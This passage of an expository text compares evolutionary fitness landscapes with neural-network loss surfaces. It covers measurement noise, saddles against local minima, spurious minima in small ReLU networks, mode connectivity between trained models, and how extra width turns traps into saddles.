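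Measurement noise creates false peaks even in complete data. It adds a random error to every fitness value, just as the Rough Mount Fuji model adds an independent random value to each point on a smooth slope, so a perfectly smooth landscape will look rugged if the measurements are poor enough. In an earlier analysis, Song and Zhang found that random errors lead researchers to overestimate ruggedness. Li and Zhang cite this result and infer that populations may reach high peaks more often than the simulations suggest.

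The TetR data support this. When Westmann and colleagues treated differences within the experimental noise as zero, many peaks merged into plateaus, and the share of walks that reached a high peak rose from 20% to between 25% and 37%. Papkou and colleagues could not reliably detect fitness differences below 5%, but high peaks remained accessible when they treated such differences as neutral.

*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* showed that, for CRP, Fis and IHF, simulated populations visited much the same genotypes whether or not the simulation allowed for noise. A reviewer would have preferred a direct test of how noise changes the number of peaks. The objection is fair, because a population can follow the same route over a landscape with far fewer peaks. The claim that these landscapes are rugged is therefore less certain than the claim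 that they are navigable.

### Navigational ruggedness

In their review, Srivastava and colleagues propose to measure where populations actually end up, instead of inferring it from peaks or basins. They define navigational ruggedness as

R_N = 1 − Σ P_reach(peak) × f_rel(peak)

The sum runs over all peaks. P_reach is the probability that a population ends on a given peak, and f_rel is that peak's fitness divided by the fitness of the highest peak. If every population reaches the highest peak, R_N is zero.

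Suppose a landscape has two peaks, one 80% as fit as the other. If half of the populations end on each peak, R_N is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1. If nine out of ten reach the higher peak, R_N falls to 0.02. A measure based on the average height of the peaks would be 0.1 in both cases.

Srivastava and colleagues compared R_N with other measures on small simulated landscapes. The number of peaks and the size of the highest peak's basin were only weakly related to R_N on most types of landscape. Average peak height predicted R_N well on House-of-Cards landscapes but much less well on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, where populations did better than predicted. Populations did worse than predicted on a landscape designed to have many low peaks with large basins.

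R_N also has limits. It measures how well populations do but not why, and it depends on how they move. In the TetR simulations, for example, 25% of populations of 100,000 reached a high peak, compared with 20% of populations of 100 million. R_N also depends on the scale of fitness. Adding alleles to a House-of-Cards landscape raised R_N when the fitness values came from a bell curve and lowered it when they came from a uniform distribution, although the pattern of uphill and downhill steps has the same statistics in both cases.

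None of these measures corrects for the small number of sites in the experiments. A genotype has 24 neighbours in the binding-site experiments and 27 in the DHFR experiment, but 3,000 in a gene of 1,000 letters. Some of the measured peaks probably have a way up through mutations at sites that the researchers held fixed. Li and Zhang leave open whether their findings apply to landscapes with many more sites. They think large plateaus may be a bigger obstacle than valleys in those landscapes.

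## Why high-dimensional loss surfaces have saddles where one expects traps

A neural network can have as few as two weights, a and b. It multiplies its input by a and then multiplies the result by b. If the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, the usual squared-error loss is

f(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, for example at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At (0, 0) it is ½, and changing only one weight leaves it at ½ because the product is still zero. One might therefore expect a local search to get stuck there.

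### A saddle with two weights

The slope is −b(1 − ab) for a and −a(1 − ab) for b, so both slopes are zero at the origin. The Hessian there has 0s on the diagonal and −1s off it, so its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. The loss curves upwards if the weights move away from zero with opposite signs and downwards if they move away with the same sign. The origin is therefore a saddle, and both weights have to change together for the loss to fall.

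Gradient descent changes both weights at every step, so it can follow the diagonal. If the weights start at (0.01, 0.01) and the learning rate is 0.1, they stay equal and at first grow by about 10% per step.

| Step | a and b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.471 |
| 40 | 0.42 | 0.341 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.076 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Someone who watched only the first 30 steps could easily conclude that training had reached a poor minimum. Starting 10,000 times closer to the origin would add only about 97 steps, because the weights grow exponentially.

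If the weights start exactly opposite, as at (0.01, −0.01), gradient descent converges to the saddle. But any deviation from exact opposites grows by about 10% per step, so a random start almost never ends there.

This surface has a barrier, because every path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) crosses a point where ab = 0 and the loss is ½. The barrier doesn't stop gradient descent from reaching one of the two solutions, because there is a way down on each side.

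### Critical points on random surfaces

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. If none of its curvatures is exactly zero, it is a minimum only if all of them are positive. For a network with a million weights, that means a million curvatures must be positive. Fisher used the same idea in his objection to Wright, illustrated earlier with coin tosses.

Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, replaced the coin with a calculation. Their surface is random but smooth: heights follow a bell curve, and nearby points have similar heights. They counted its critical points by height and by the share of curvatures that are negative. In many dimensions, a histogram of the curvatures at a typical critical point is a semicircle. The semicircle has the same width at every height, but its centre moves. At average height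 it is centred on zero, so half of the curvatures are negative. Lower down it shifts towards positive values, and below a threshold height all the curvatures are positive. Their formula gives these shares:

| Distance down from average height to the threshold | Negative curvatures at a typical critical point |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% |
| 100% | None |

In a million dimensions, a typical critical point 90% of the way down still has about 19,000 independent directions in which the surface curves downwards.

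In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) applied this result to neural networks. They argued that the main difficulty in training was saddles rather than poor local minima, because the flat ground around a saddle slows the search and makes the saddle look like a minimum. To test this, they located critical points of a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. As predicted, critical points with higher loss had a larger share of negative curvatures. However, the curvatures did not form a semicircle, and a large number of them were close to zero.

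Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) by comparing a network to a spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with irregularly aligned atoms. In their model, the lowest critical points lie in a band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside this band falls exponentially as the network grows. They conjectured that gradient descent ends in the band.

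The height of the minima matters more here than the number of saddles, because a search that escapes every saddle still ends at some minimum. In Bray and Dean's formulas, most minima lie at one particular height, at or above the threshold. But a larger region contains more critical points at every height, so its deepest minimum can be well below the typical one. The formulas therefore don't quite support Dauphin and colleagues' summary of the theory, that all local minima are likely to have a loss very close to the lowest possible.

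Mathematicians still study random surfaces. *Expected number density of critical points of smooth Gaussian random fields* (2026) gives explicit formulas for any number of dimensions, with cosmology as a main application. But the theory is now mostly of historical interest as an explanation of why neural networks train well.

### How real networks differ from random surfaces

In the spin-glass comparison, the output of a network is a sum over paths, each a chain of connections from one input to the output. The comparison requires several assumptions:

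- The inputs to different paths are independent random numbers.
- Every path is equally likely to be active, whatever the input.
- Most weights are redundant, so a much smaller set of distinct values could replace them.
- These values are spread almost evenly through the network.
- The squares of the weights have a fixed average.

The first two are false for a real network. A network that takes 784-pixel images and has two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output has 1.96 million paths but only 41,750 weights. Each pixel feeds the same value into 2,500 paths, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise. In this network, a ReLU neuron that outputs zero shuts off 39,200 paths, and whether it does so depends on the image.

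The theory's proponents Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) called its assumptions "possibly unrealistic" in *Open Problem* and asked whether anyone could drop some of them. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, removed only one, the restriction to ReLU neurons. Huang and Deng (2026) write in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that the assumptions of independence and redundancy are still unverified for practical networks.

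Real networks also have symmetries that a random surface lacks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. A layer of 50 neurons therefore has 50! equivalent arrangements, about 3 × 10⁶⁴. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, built paths between such arrangements by gradually making two neurons identical and then exchanging them. The point where the neurons become identical is a critical point with at most one negative curvature and at least as many zero curvatures as there are neurons in the next layer. A single hidden layer of 50 neurons has at least 24 times as many of these points as equivalent global minima. Some are saddles and others may be local minima. For two-layer networks, *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary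 Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) shows that if one of the curvatures for the duplicated neuron's input weights is negative, certain ways of dividing the output weight between the two copies produce a saddle.

Curvatures near zero matter because the random-surface argument relies on the signs of the curvatures. Huang and Deng report that trained networks consistently have a few large curvatures and many near zero. In a direction with almost no curvature, the sign gives little indication of how far the loss will rise or fall.

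Some proofs don't assume the loss surface is random. One shows that in linear networks, whose neurons only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, every local minimum of the squared-error loss is also a global minimum. Huang and Deng caution that this result does not extend to cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

### How training gets off a saddle

Along a direction with negative curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the saddle by about 1 + η|λ|, where η is the learning rate. In the two-weight example, |λ| is 1, so a 10,000-fold increase in distance takes about 97 steps. If |λ| were 0.001, it would take about 92,000. Brea and colleagues cite a proof by Lee and colleagues that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to local minima if every saddle has at least one direction of negative curvature, but the proof does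 not limit how many steps this takes.

Noise from random batches of training examples pushes the weights off the few paths that lead into a saddle. Once the weights have moved even slightly in the downward direction, gradient descent carries them away from the saddle. Adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, can escape faster because they make the noise near a critical point more even in all directions, according to a study cited in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025).

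But batch noise does not always help. If a and b are both exactly zero, every training example gives a gradient of zero, so every batch does too. Likewise, two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates from every batch, so they stay identical. Engineers avoid both problems by starting from random weights.

Escape is much slower when a saddle has no negative curvature at all. With a third weight, the loss becomes ½(1 − abc)², and every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero. The loss still falls when all three weights grow together, but the slope is now proportional to the square of the weights' size. With the same learning rate as before, weights of 0.01 take about 1,000 steps to reach 0.5, compared with about 40 for the two-weight network. Weights of 0.000001 take about ten million. Saddles of this kind occur in networks with two or more hidden layers,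 and *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* mentions studies in which training ended at one instead of at a minimum. (Similar plateaus appear while networks learn circuits.)

Whether training escapes a saddle also depends on the optimization method. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, which speeds up progress on flat ground. But dividing by a negative curvature reverses the step, so it points uphill. From (0.01, 0.01), one Newton step takes each weight to about −0.000002, almost exactly onto the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues used this flaw to find critical points for their test. They also proposed dividing by the curvature's absolute value, which keeps the step pointing downhill. On a small regression problem in *Nonlinear discretizations and Newton's method* (2025), all 15 runs with this correction reached one of the two minima.

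Very large steps can also leave a network at a saddle. *Flatland* (2026) describes failed training runs in which the gradient was almost zero, the loss curved upward in some directions and downward in others, and the network classified no better than chance.

### Small networks with real traps

*Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) proves that bad local minima exist even in a very simple setting. A teacher network adds up the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are at right angles to one another. A student network, also a sum of ReLU neurons, has to reproduce the teacher's output for random inputs. If the student also has k neurons, copying the teacher's weights gives a loss of zero.

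Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each network size. When a run stopped at a loss above zero, they used exact arithmetic to check that a true local minimum lay within about two millionths of that point.

| Neurons in the teacher | Runs trapped, student of equal size | Runs trapped, student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
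| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | Not tested |

The student with 20 neurons has 400 weights. If each curvature at a critical point were independently as likely to be positive as negative, fewer than one critical point in 10¹²⁰ would be a minimum, yet gradient descent ended at a bad minimum in 94% of runs. Counting critical points therefore isn't enough to predict where a search will stop. Bray and Dean similarly noted that in physicists' simulations, the way researchers prepare a system may bias which critical points they find.

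One trap in the six-neuron case shows how the weights constrain one another. Five student neurons each nearly match a teacher neuron, but each also reproduces part of the sixth teacher neuron's output. The remaining student neuron points partly away from that sixth teacher neuron, which it should match. To reach zero loss, it would have to turn around while the other five stopped reproducing the sixth's output, but every small step in that direction raises the loss.

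The loss at these traps is fairly low. With 20 neurons, it averaged 0.033, while always guessing the teacher's average output would give about 3.4. But larger students got trapped more often, which contradicts the hope that bad minima disappear as networks grow. Safran and Shamir found no traps when the student had at least two more neurons than the teacher, though they tested only up to 20 neurons. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns certain families of these minima into saddles.

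The setting is artificial, with fixed output weights and no batch noise, but small size also seems to cause problems in practical networks. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and found that barriers between solutions can arise when models are small or the training data are poor.

### Where trained networks stop

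Training of large language models does not seem to stop at textbook minima. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, measured curvature at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. Negative curvature persisted throughout training, but after the initial warm-up phase the most negative curvature was less than a tenth the size of the most positive.

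Researchers usually measure the loss's lowest curvature on a single batch. This exaggerates how much the loss curves downwards, because the lowest curvature on one batch is, on average, below the lowest curvature on all the data. Cai and colleagues developed an estimate that avoids this bias and still found negative curvature.

If the downward curvature stayed fixed, the weights would move away along these directions faster and faster, whatever the learning rate, but training remained stable in the actual runs. The downward curvature is therefore only local and does not imply a long descent that training has missed. These checkpoints are also not strictly critical points, because the networks were still learning.

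The learning rate η also affects where a network settles. Along a direction with positive curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot further and further if λ is greater than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature usually rises to about this limit and stays there while the loss keeps falling. Cai and colleagues often found language models near an equivalent limit, but not when batches were small or after a large enough cut in the learning rate.

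Studies of smaller networks also find little curvature in most directions. In *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026), the lowest curvature at the end of training was generally close to zero. One method that searches for flat regions sometimes stopped at points with clearly negative curvature, and a plot of the loss around one such point showed an obvious saddle.

The choice of optimiser affects which solutions a network reaches. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) trained four types of small network on images of handwritten digits. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches, with a quasi-Newton method, which uses all the data and estimates the curvature from successive gradients. For each type of network and each method, they trained from 75 random starting points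 and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. Then they searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions from each set of 48.

The quasi-Newton method reached much lower training loss, so SGD had not stopped at the lowest points available. But the quasi-Newton solutions were further apart, and in three of the four network types the paths between them crossed higher loss. With prolonged training, these solutions also tended to fit the training images too closely, without doing better on new ones.

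This is good evidence that deeper, more isolated solutions exist and that SGD usually doesn't find them. The two methods differ in both batch noise and their use of curvature, so the comparison doesn't show which is responsible. Yu and Morozov took the lowest point of each training run as a solution, but that point may not be a local minimum. The barriers they measured are upper limits, because a path with a lower barrier could exist.

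### Fisher's argument in continuous and discrete space

Fisher and the theorists of random surfaces both expected apparent local optima to turn out to be saddles once more dimensions were added. But if each dimension is one position in the DNA, as in *A framework for evolutionary systems biology*, a population has only a few possible steps along each dimension.

On a House-of-Cards landscape, where fitness is random, a genotype's chance of being a peak depends on its height, much as in Bray and Dean's calculation. A genotype fitter than a fraction x of all others is a peak with probability xⁿ, where n is the number of neighbours. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 neighbours, so a genotype fitter than 99% of the others has about a 1 in 12 trillion chance of being a peak, while one fitter than 99.99% has a 74% chance.

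The diagonal makes a bigger difference. Suppose each weight in the two-weight network has a small cost, so that the loss becomes

½(1 − ab)² + 0.05(a² + b²)

Changing either weight alone from zero now raises the loss. If the weights can only be 0 or 1, like two alleles, the loss is 0.50 at (0, 0), 0.55 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.10 at (1, 1). This is reciprocal sign epistasis, and a population that changes one site at a time faces a valley. But if the weights can take any value, the origin is still a saddle, with curvatures of 1.1 and −0.9, and gradient descent can leave it along the diagonal without raising the loss.

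## How extra parameters connect low-loss regions

Two training runs of the same network from different random starts end with very different weights but about the same loss. A curved path between the two solutions can keep the loss low all the way. Researchers call this mode connectivity, a "mode" being one trained solution. The two solutions therefore need not lie in separate basins, even though averaging their weights usually gives a network that performs terribly.

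### What a barrier measures

Write θ_A and θ_B for the weights of the two networks and L for the loss. On the straight line between them, the barrier is

B = max over λ of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

where λ runs from 0 to 1. The subtracted terms are a weighted average of the losses at the two ends, so a mere difference between the ends doesn't count as a barrier. If B is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity. The same comparison works along a curve, but it then gives only an upper limit.

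### Two neurons that swap places

Some barriers come only from how we order the neurons. For example, a network of two ReLU neurons can compute |x|. Neuron 1 multiplies the input by 1, so it responds to positive inputs. Neuron 2 multiplies the input by −1, so it responds to negative inputs. The output is their sum. Swapping the neurons gives a second set of weights that computes the same function.

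Halfway along the straight line between the two versions, both input weights are zero, and so is the output. Suppose the training inputs are 1 and −1, each with correct output 1, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over both. The loss then rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 along the line, although the networks at the two ends differ only in how their units are numbered.

A better route lowers this barrier but can't remove it. For the two neurons to swap, each input weight has to change sign. When one weight is zero, only the other neuron responds, and it can respond to only one of the two inputs, so the loss is at least ½.

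A third neuron removes the barrier entirely. Each cell below gives a neuron's input weight and then its output weight.

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, neuron 3 idle | 1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Neuron 3 takes over from neuron 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Neuron 1 turns round | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Neuron 1 takes over from neuron 2 | −1, 1 | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Neuron 2 turns round | −1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
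| Neuron 2 takes over from neuron 3 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The loss stays at zero because output weight moves only between neurons that respond identically, and a neuron's input weights change direction only while its output weight is zero.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a general version. Suppose a network has just enough neurons to reach zero loss, and its zero-loss solution is unique apart from reordering the neurons. If it has two hidden layers of 50 neurons each, there are (50!)², or about 10¹²⁹, isolated copies of that solution. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all the copies into a single connected region.

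If a network has no spare neuron, merging two neurons in the same layer frees one. Brea and colleagues showed that after the merger, that layer's neurons can be moved into any order at constant loss. Reordering therefore raises the loss by no more than doing without one neuron would. In the |x| example this increase is ½, the lowest loss that a single neuron can reach.

### Curved paths between trained networks

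Independently trained networks usually differ by more than the order of their neurons. In 2018 two groups separately found low-loss paths between such networks.

The simpler method comes from Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. They held both trained networks fixed and added a third set of weights, θ, as the bend in a path of two straight segments. With ŵ₁ for the first network, the first segment is

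φ(t) = (1 − 2t)ŵ₁ + 2tθ, for t from 0 to ½

and the second runs from θ to the other network in the same way. Each training step picks a random point on the path, computes the gradient of the loss there and moves the bend to lower it. After many steps, the whole path lies low.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test error along the straight line between two VGG-16 networks reached 90%, no better than guessing. For two newer network designs, it peaked at 80% and 66%. Along the bent paths, training loss and test error hardly changed.

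The networks along the path make different errors, so the path does more than rescale weights without changing what the network does. Garipov and colleagues showed this by combining the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network 40% of the way along. The combination was as accurate as combining the predictions of the two ends. There was also more than one such path. Two runs of the method put the bend at points 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 units between the ends.

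In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method chemists use to trace how molecules rearrange. They placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained networks and let each move downhill in loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none slid towards the ends. Where the loss between neighbours was still high, they inserted more networks. For modern image networks, training loss along the finished chain was essentially flat, while test error rose slightly.

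They also saved work by noting that a path from A to B and another from B to C make a path from A to C, whose highest point is the higher of the two paths' peaks. Connecting every solution to the same one is therefore enough to limit the barrier between any pair.

Draxler and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Ballard and colleagues in which high barriers separated the solutions of a network with three hidden neurons, but disappeared when the network had more neurons.

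### Straight paths between language models

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if two trained networks are wide enough, the loss barriers on the straight line between them come from differences in neuron order. Reordering one network's neurons to match the other's should then remove the barriers. Ainsworth and colleagues later did so for image networks, but their ResNet-20 models had to be 32 times the standard width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues report in *BUMP* (2026) that at standard or double width, the barriers remain large even after reordering.

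For transformers, the design behind language models, reordering isn't enough. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used further changes that leave the output unchanged. The most important involves the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. One can rotate this list like an arrow in space, provided every layer's weights undo the rotation when reading and reapply it when writing. The normalisation between layers doesn't interfere, because it depends only on the arrow's length.

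Their best method learns the reordering and the rotation together. It repeatedly averages the two networks in roughly equal parts, measures the loss of the averaged network, and adjusts the reordering and rotation to lower that loss. The table gives the barriers for two small GPT-2 models with six layers and for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

| How the second network is matched to the first | GPT-2 | Vision transformer |
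|---|---|---|
| No matching | 4.35 | 1.69 |
| By the neurons' activity | 4.04 | 1.27 |
| Learned, reordering only | 1.58 | 0.45 |
| By the weights, with rotation | 1.57 | 0.36 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Because a language model's loss is logarithmic, a barrier of 4.35 means that the probability of the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 77, and a barrier of 0.41 means that it falls by a factor of about 1.5. So a low barrier remains on the straight path between the GPT-2 models.

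Bending the path between matched networks removes most of the remaining barrier. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined the learned matching with a bent path like that of Garipov and colleagues. For GPT-2 models trained on five text datasets, this reduced the barriers from between 0.18 and 0.45 on the straight line to between 0.01 and 0.06.

### Solutions from different optimisers

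Zhang and colleagues also tested whether different optimisers put networks in separate low-loss regions. They compared AdamW, long the standard for language models, with the newer Muon. Training with AdamW produces weight matrices that act very strongly in a few directions, while Muon's matrices spread their effect more evenly. They found a low-loss path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, and the loss was between 3.48 and 3.55 at every point they list. The weight matrices changed gradually from one type to the other along the path, so it went through networks that neither optimiser would normally produce.

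In small networks, the choice of optimiser can matter much more. The proof extends the |x| example to inputs that come in several opposite pairs. A ReLU neuron of this kind responds to only one member of each pair, so two neurons have to divide every pair between them. With d pairs there can be 2ᵈ such divisions, and each gives a separate zero-loss region. AdamW favours solutions in which no single weight is large, and Muon favours those in which no weight matrix stretches its input much. For data chosen so that the two optimisers favour different divisions, every path between their solutions reaches a loss of at least ½.

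In wide networks, all the zero-loss solutions belong to one connected region. The parts that suit different optimisers may or may not touch each other.

### Width without matching

In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) trained image networks at 16 or 32 times the standard width and averaged their weights without first reordering the neurons to match. The averaged networks were only 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. This suggests that the larger number of possible reorderings is not the only reason wide networks can be averaged with little loss of accuracy.

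These networks still had high loss because they were underconfident. Ito and colleagues corrected this with temperature calibration, which multiplies all of a network's output scores by one constant. This changes how confident the network is, but not which class it ranks first. After calibration, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.09.

The cause of the underconfidence also explains why averaging works at all. Let W_A and W_B be the weights of one layer in the two networks, and z_A and z_B the activity coming into it. If the averaged network's incoming activity is the average of the two, the layer computes

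½(W_A + W_B) · ½(z_A + z_B) = ¼(W_A z_A + W_B z_B + W_A z_B + W_B z_A)

The last two terms mix one network's weights with the other's activity. If these terms are close to zero, the two networks run inside the averaged one without interfering with each other, but their signals weaken at every layer, which calibration corrects. Without it, the output after three layers is a quarter of the average of the two original outputs.

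The mixed terms are small only if each network uses few of the directions available to it. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, the networks used more directions and the connectivity disappeared. Width therefore helps here by making room for both solutions at once, so the connectivity doesn't show that the two runs found the same solution. The method needs such wide networks that the experiments were limited to simple image datasets.

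Even where matching works, the straight path isn't perfectly level. Kiss and colleagues measured test accuracy along it and found a small peak near each end, which they have not explained. For ResNet-20 at 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way towards a matched partner raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, before it fell again towards the middle. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain.

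### Room to rebuild a network

The three-neuron table is a small case of a more general construction. Suppose networks A and B have one hidden layer and each still works with half of its neurons removed. A path from A to B first shifts A's function into one half of the layer and builds B's working half in the idle neurons. It then reduces A's output weights to zero while raising B's from zero. During this step, the output is a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. With squared error or cross-entropy, the loss of that average is never higher than the same weighted average of the two losses, so the step creates no barrier. Finally, the path rebuilds the rest of B in the half that A occupied.

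According to *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025), Kuditipudi and colleagues proved that low-loss paths connect deeper ReLU networks if both networks tolerate having neurons removed. Shevchenko and Mondelli then showed that wider networks are more connected because training leaves them more tolerant of this removal.

Other proofs need no such tolerance, but they require very wide networks. Nguyen's 2021 result covers networks whose first hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples. A language model trained on a billion examples would need more than a billion neurons in that layer, so the theorem can't explain the paths between GPT-2 models.

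Width helps connect low-loss regions only if the network has more neurons than the task needs. Zhao and colleagues studied linear networks in which every layer has exactly as many neurons as the data have dimensions. With l layers, the zero-loss solutions form 2^(l − 1) separate regions. This number doesn't depend on width, because a wider network of this kind must also fit data with more dimensions. The smallest case is the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − ab)², which has one region where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. A second hidden neuron would connect them, because it could produce the correct output while the first pair of weights changed sign.

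### How a trap becomes a saddle

So far the paths have joined solutions that are already good. Extra neurons can also open a way out of bad ones.

In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) returned to the student and teacher networks in which gradient descent often got trapped. At a trap, they replaced one neuron with two that point in the same direction and add up to the original. The network's output is unchanged and the slope of the loss is still zero, but the two neurons can now move in opposite directions.

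A neuron that squares its input shows why this helps. Suppose a network should compute 2x² + y² and has a single neuron, which outputs (ux + vy)². If x and y are independent and follow a bell curve, the best setting ignores y, so v = 0. A small v would add the wanted term v²y², but also an unwanted 2uvxy, which would raise the loss by more than the wanted term lowered it. Now split the neuron and give one copy +v and the other −v:

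(ux + vy)² + (ux − vy)² = 2u²x² + 2v²y²

The unwanted terms cancel, and the loss falls as soon as v moves away from zero. The old minimum has become a saddle.

Safran and colleagues proved that a trap in a student network has at least one neuron that can be split to turn the trap into a saddle, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to no more than the number of teacher neurons. They couldn't prove that every trap meets this condition, so they ran gradient descent 500 times at each size they tested, from 6 to 100 neurons. Every trap they found met the condition, and splitting any of its neurons turned it into a saddle.

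A zero-loss network still has zero loss however one splits its neurons. Widening a network therefore spreads out the good solutions, and it also creates paths of decreasing loss away from the bad ones.

The result covers only traps inherited from the narrower network. In the earlier runs by Safran and Shamir, students with one extra neuron still often got stuck when the teacher was large. Slightly wider networks, at least, must therefore have some traps of their own.

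Şimşek and colleagues found, by counting saddles, that they can also hinder training. In a widened network, the zero-loss region consists of many flat pieces, and so do the critical points inherited from networks too narrow for the task. For a task that needs 30 neurons, their formulas give a 31-neuron network about 6.6 pieces of inherited critical points for every zero-loss piece, counting only those from a single minimum of the 29-neuron network. In a 300-neuron network, there is less than one inherited piece from all narrower networks combined for every 26,000 zero-loss pieces, provided the narrower networks have few distinct critical points.

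These counts of pieces don't measure the chance of landing on one, but training showed the same trend. On a task that needed four neurons, networks with five neurons reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 reached it from all 50.

### Extra width and the extra-dimensional bypass

The way extra parameters connect low-loss regions closely resembles Conrad's extra-dimensional bypass in some respects, though the comparison is misleading in others. In Conrad's bypass, an additional site or allele gives a population an uphill route around a fitness valley.

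| | Bypass in evolution | Extra width in a network |
|---|---|---|
| What adds the dimensions | Further sites and alleles that mutations can change | Neurons that an engineer adds before training |
| How the search uses them | Usually one mutation at a time, each of which has to arise and spread | All parameters can move at every step |
| What they cost | Upkeep of spare parts, and more routes to other peaks | Computing time and memory, which the loss leaves out |
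| The new route | Uphill at every step | Downhill from a former trap, but flat between two good solutions |

Splitting a neuron where training is trapped is a true counterpart of the evolutionary bypass around a fitness valley, because it opens a way from an apparent optimum to something better. A path between two trained networks is more like a neutral network in biology. Performance is the same all along the path, so there is no gradient to follow from one end to the other. Researchers find these paths by fixing both ends and optimising everything in between, which no ordinary training run does. The existence of such paths, called mode connectivity, is good evidence that good solutions aren't isolated, but weak evidence that a network stuck at a poor solution could escape.

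A spare neuron is also more versatile than a spare allele. It can copy any neuron in its layer, which is why adding one created a way out of every local minimum that Safran and colleagues checked. An extra allele changes only its own site, and whether it helps depends on how it interacts with the alleles at other sites. In the GB1 protein, a third amino acid provided a path around only some of the valleys.

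An engineer can add thousands of neurons before training because they will probably make training easier, whereas selection tends to remove a spare gene that reduces fitness now, even if it might become useful later.

### A prediction about gene regulation

In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) applies the argument about extra parameters back to biology. He discusses generalisation, meaning good performance in situations new to the system, rather than valley crossing.

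Frank starts from a surprising result in machine learning. As a neural network gains parameters, its error on new inputs first falls, then rises near the size at which it can just fit its training data, and then falls again as it grows far beyond that size. In Frank's analogy, the connections that regulate genes are the parameters, past environments are the training data, and new environments are the test data. Frank asks which genotypes evolution finds on Gavrilets's connected networks, and how well those genotypes would do if conditions changed.

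Frank predicts that organisms with more complex gene regulation generalise better, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. He also predicts that older regulatory circuits generalise better than recent ones, but he presents no new data.

They depend on two assumptions that may fail. Frank expects selection against complexity to be weak, but selection may remove spare regulation as it removes other spare parts that burden the organism. He also assumes that learning favours simple solutions among the many that fit equally well. One reason he gives is that simple solutions fill larger regions of parameter space, which could also be true under mutation and selection. But the theory he draws on is about gradient-based learning, and nobody has shown that the evolution of gene networks favours simple solutions in the same way. A comparison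 of yeast with bacteria would be hard to interpret in any case, because they differ in much more than the number of their regulatory connections.

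## How evolution builds structures whose parts need one another

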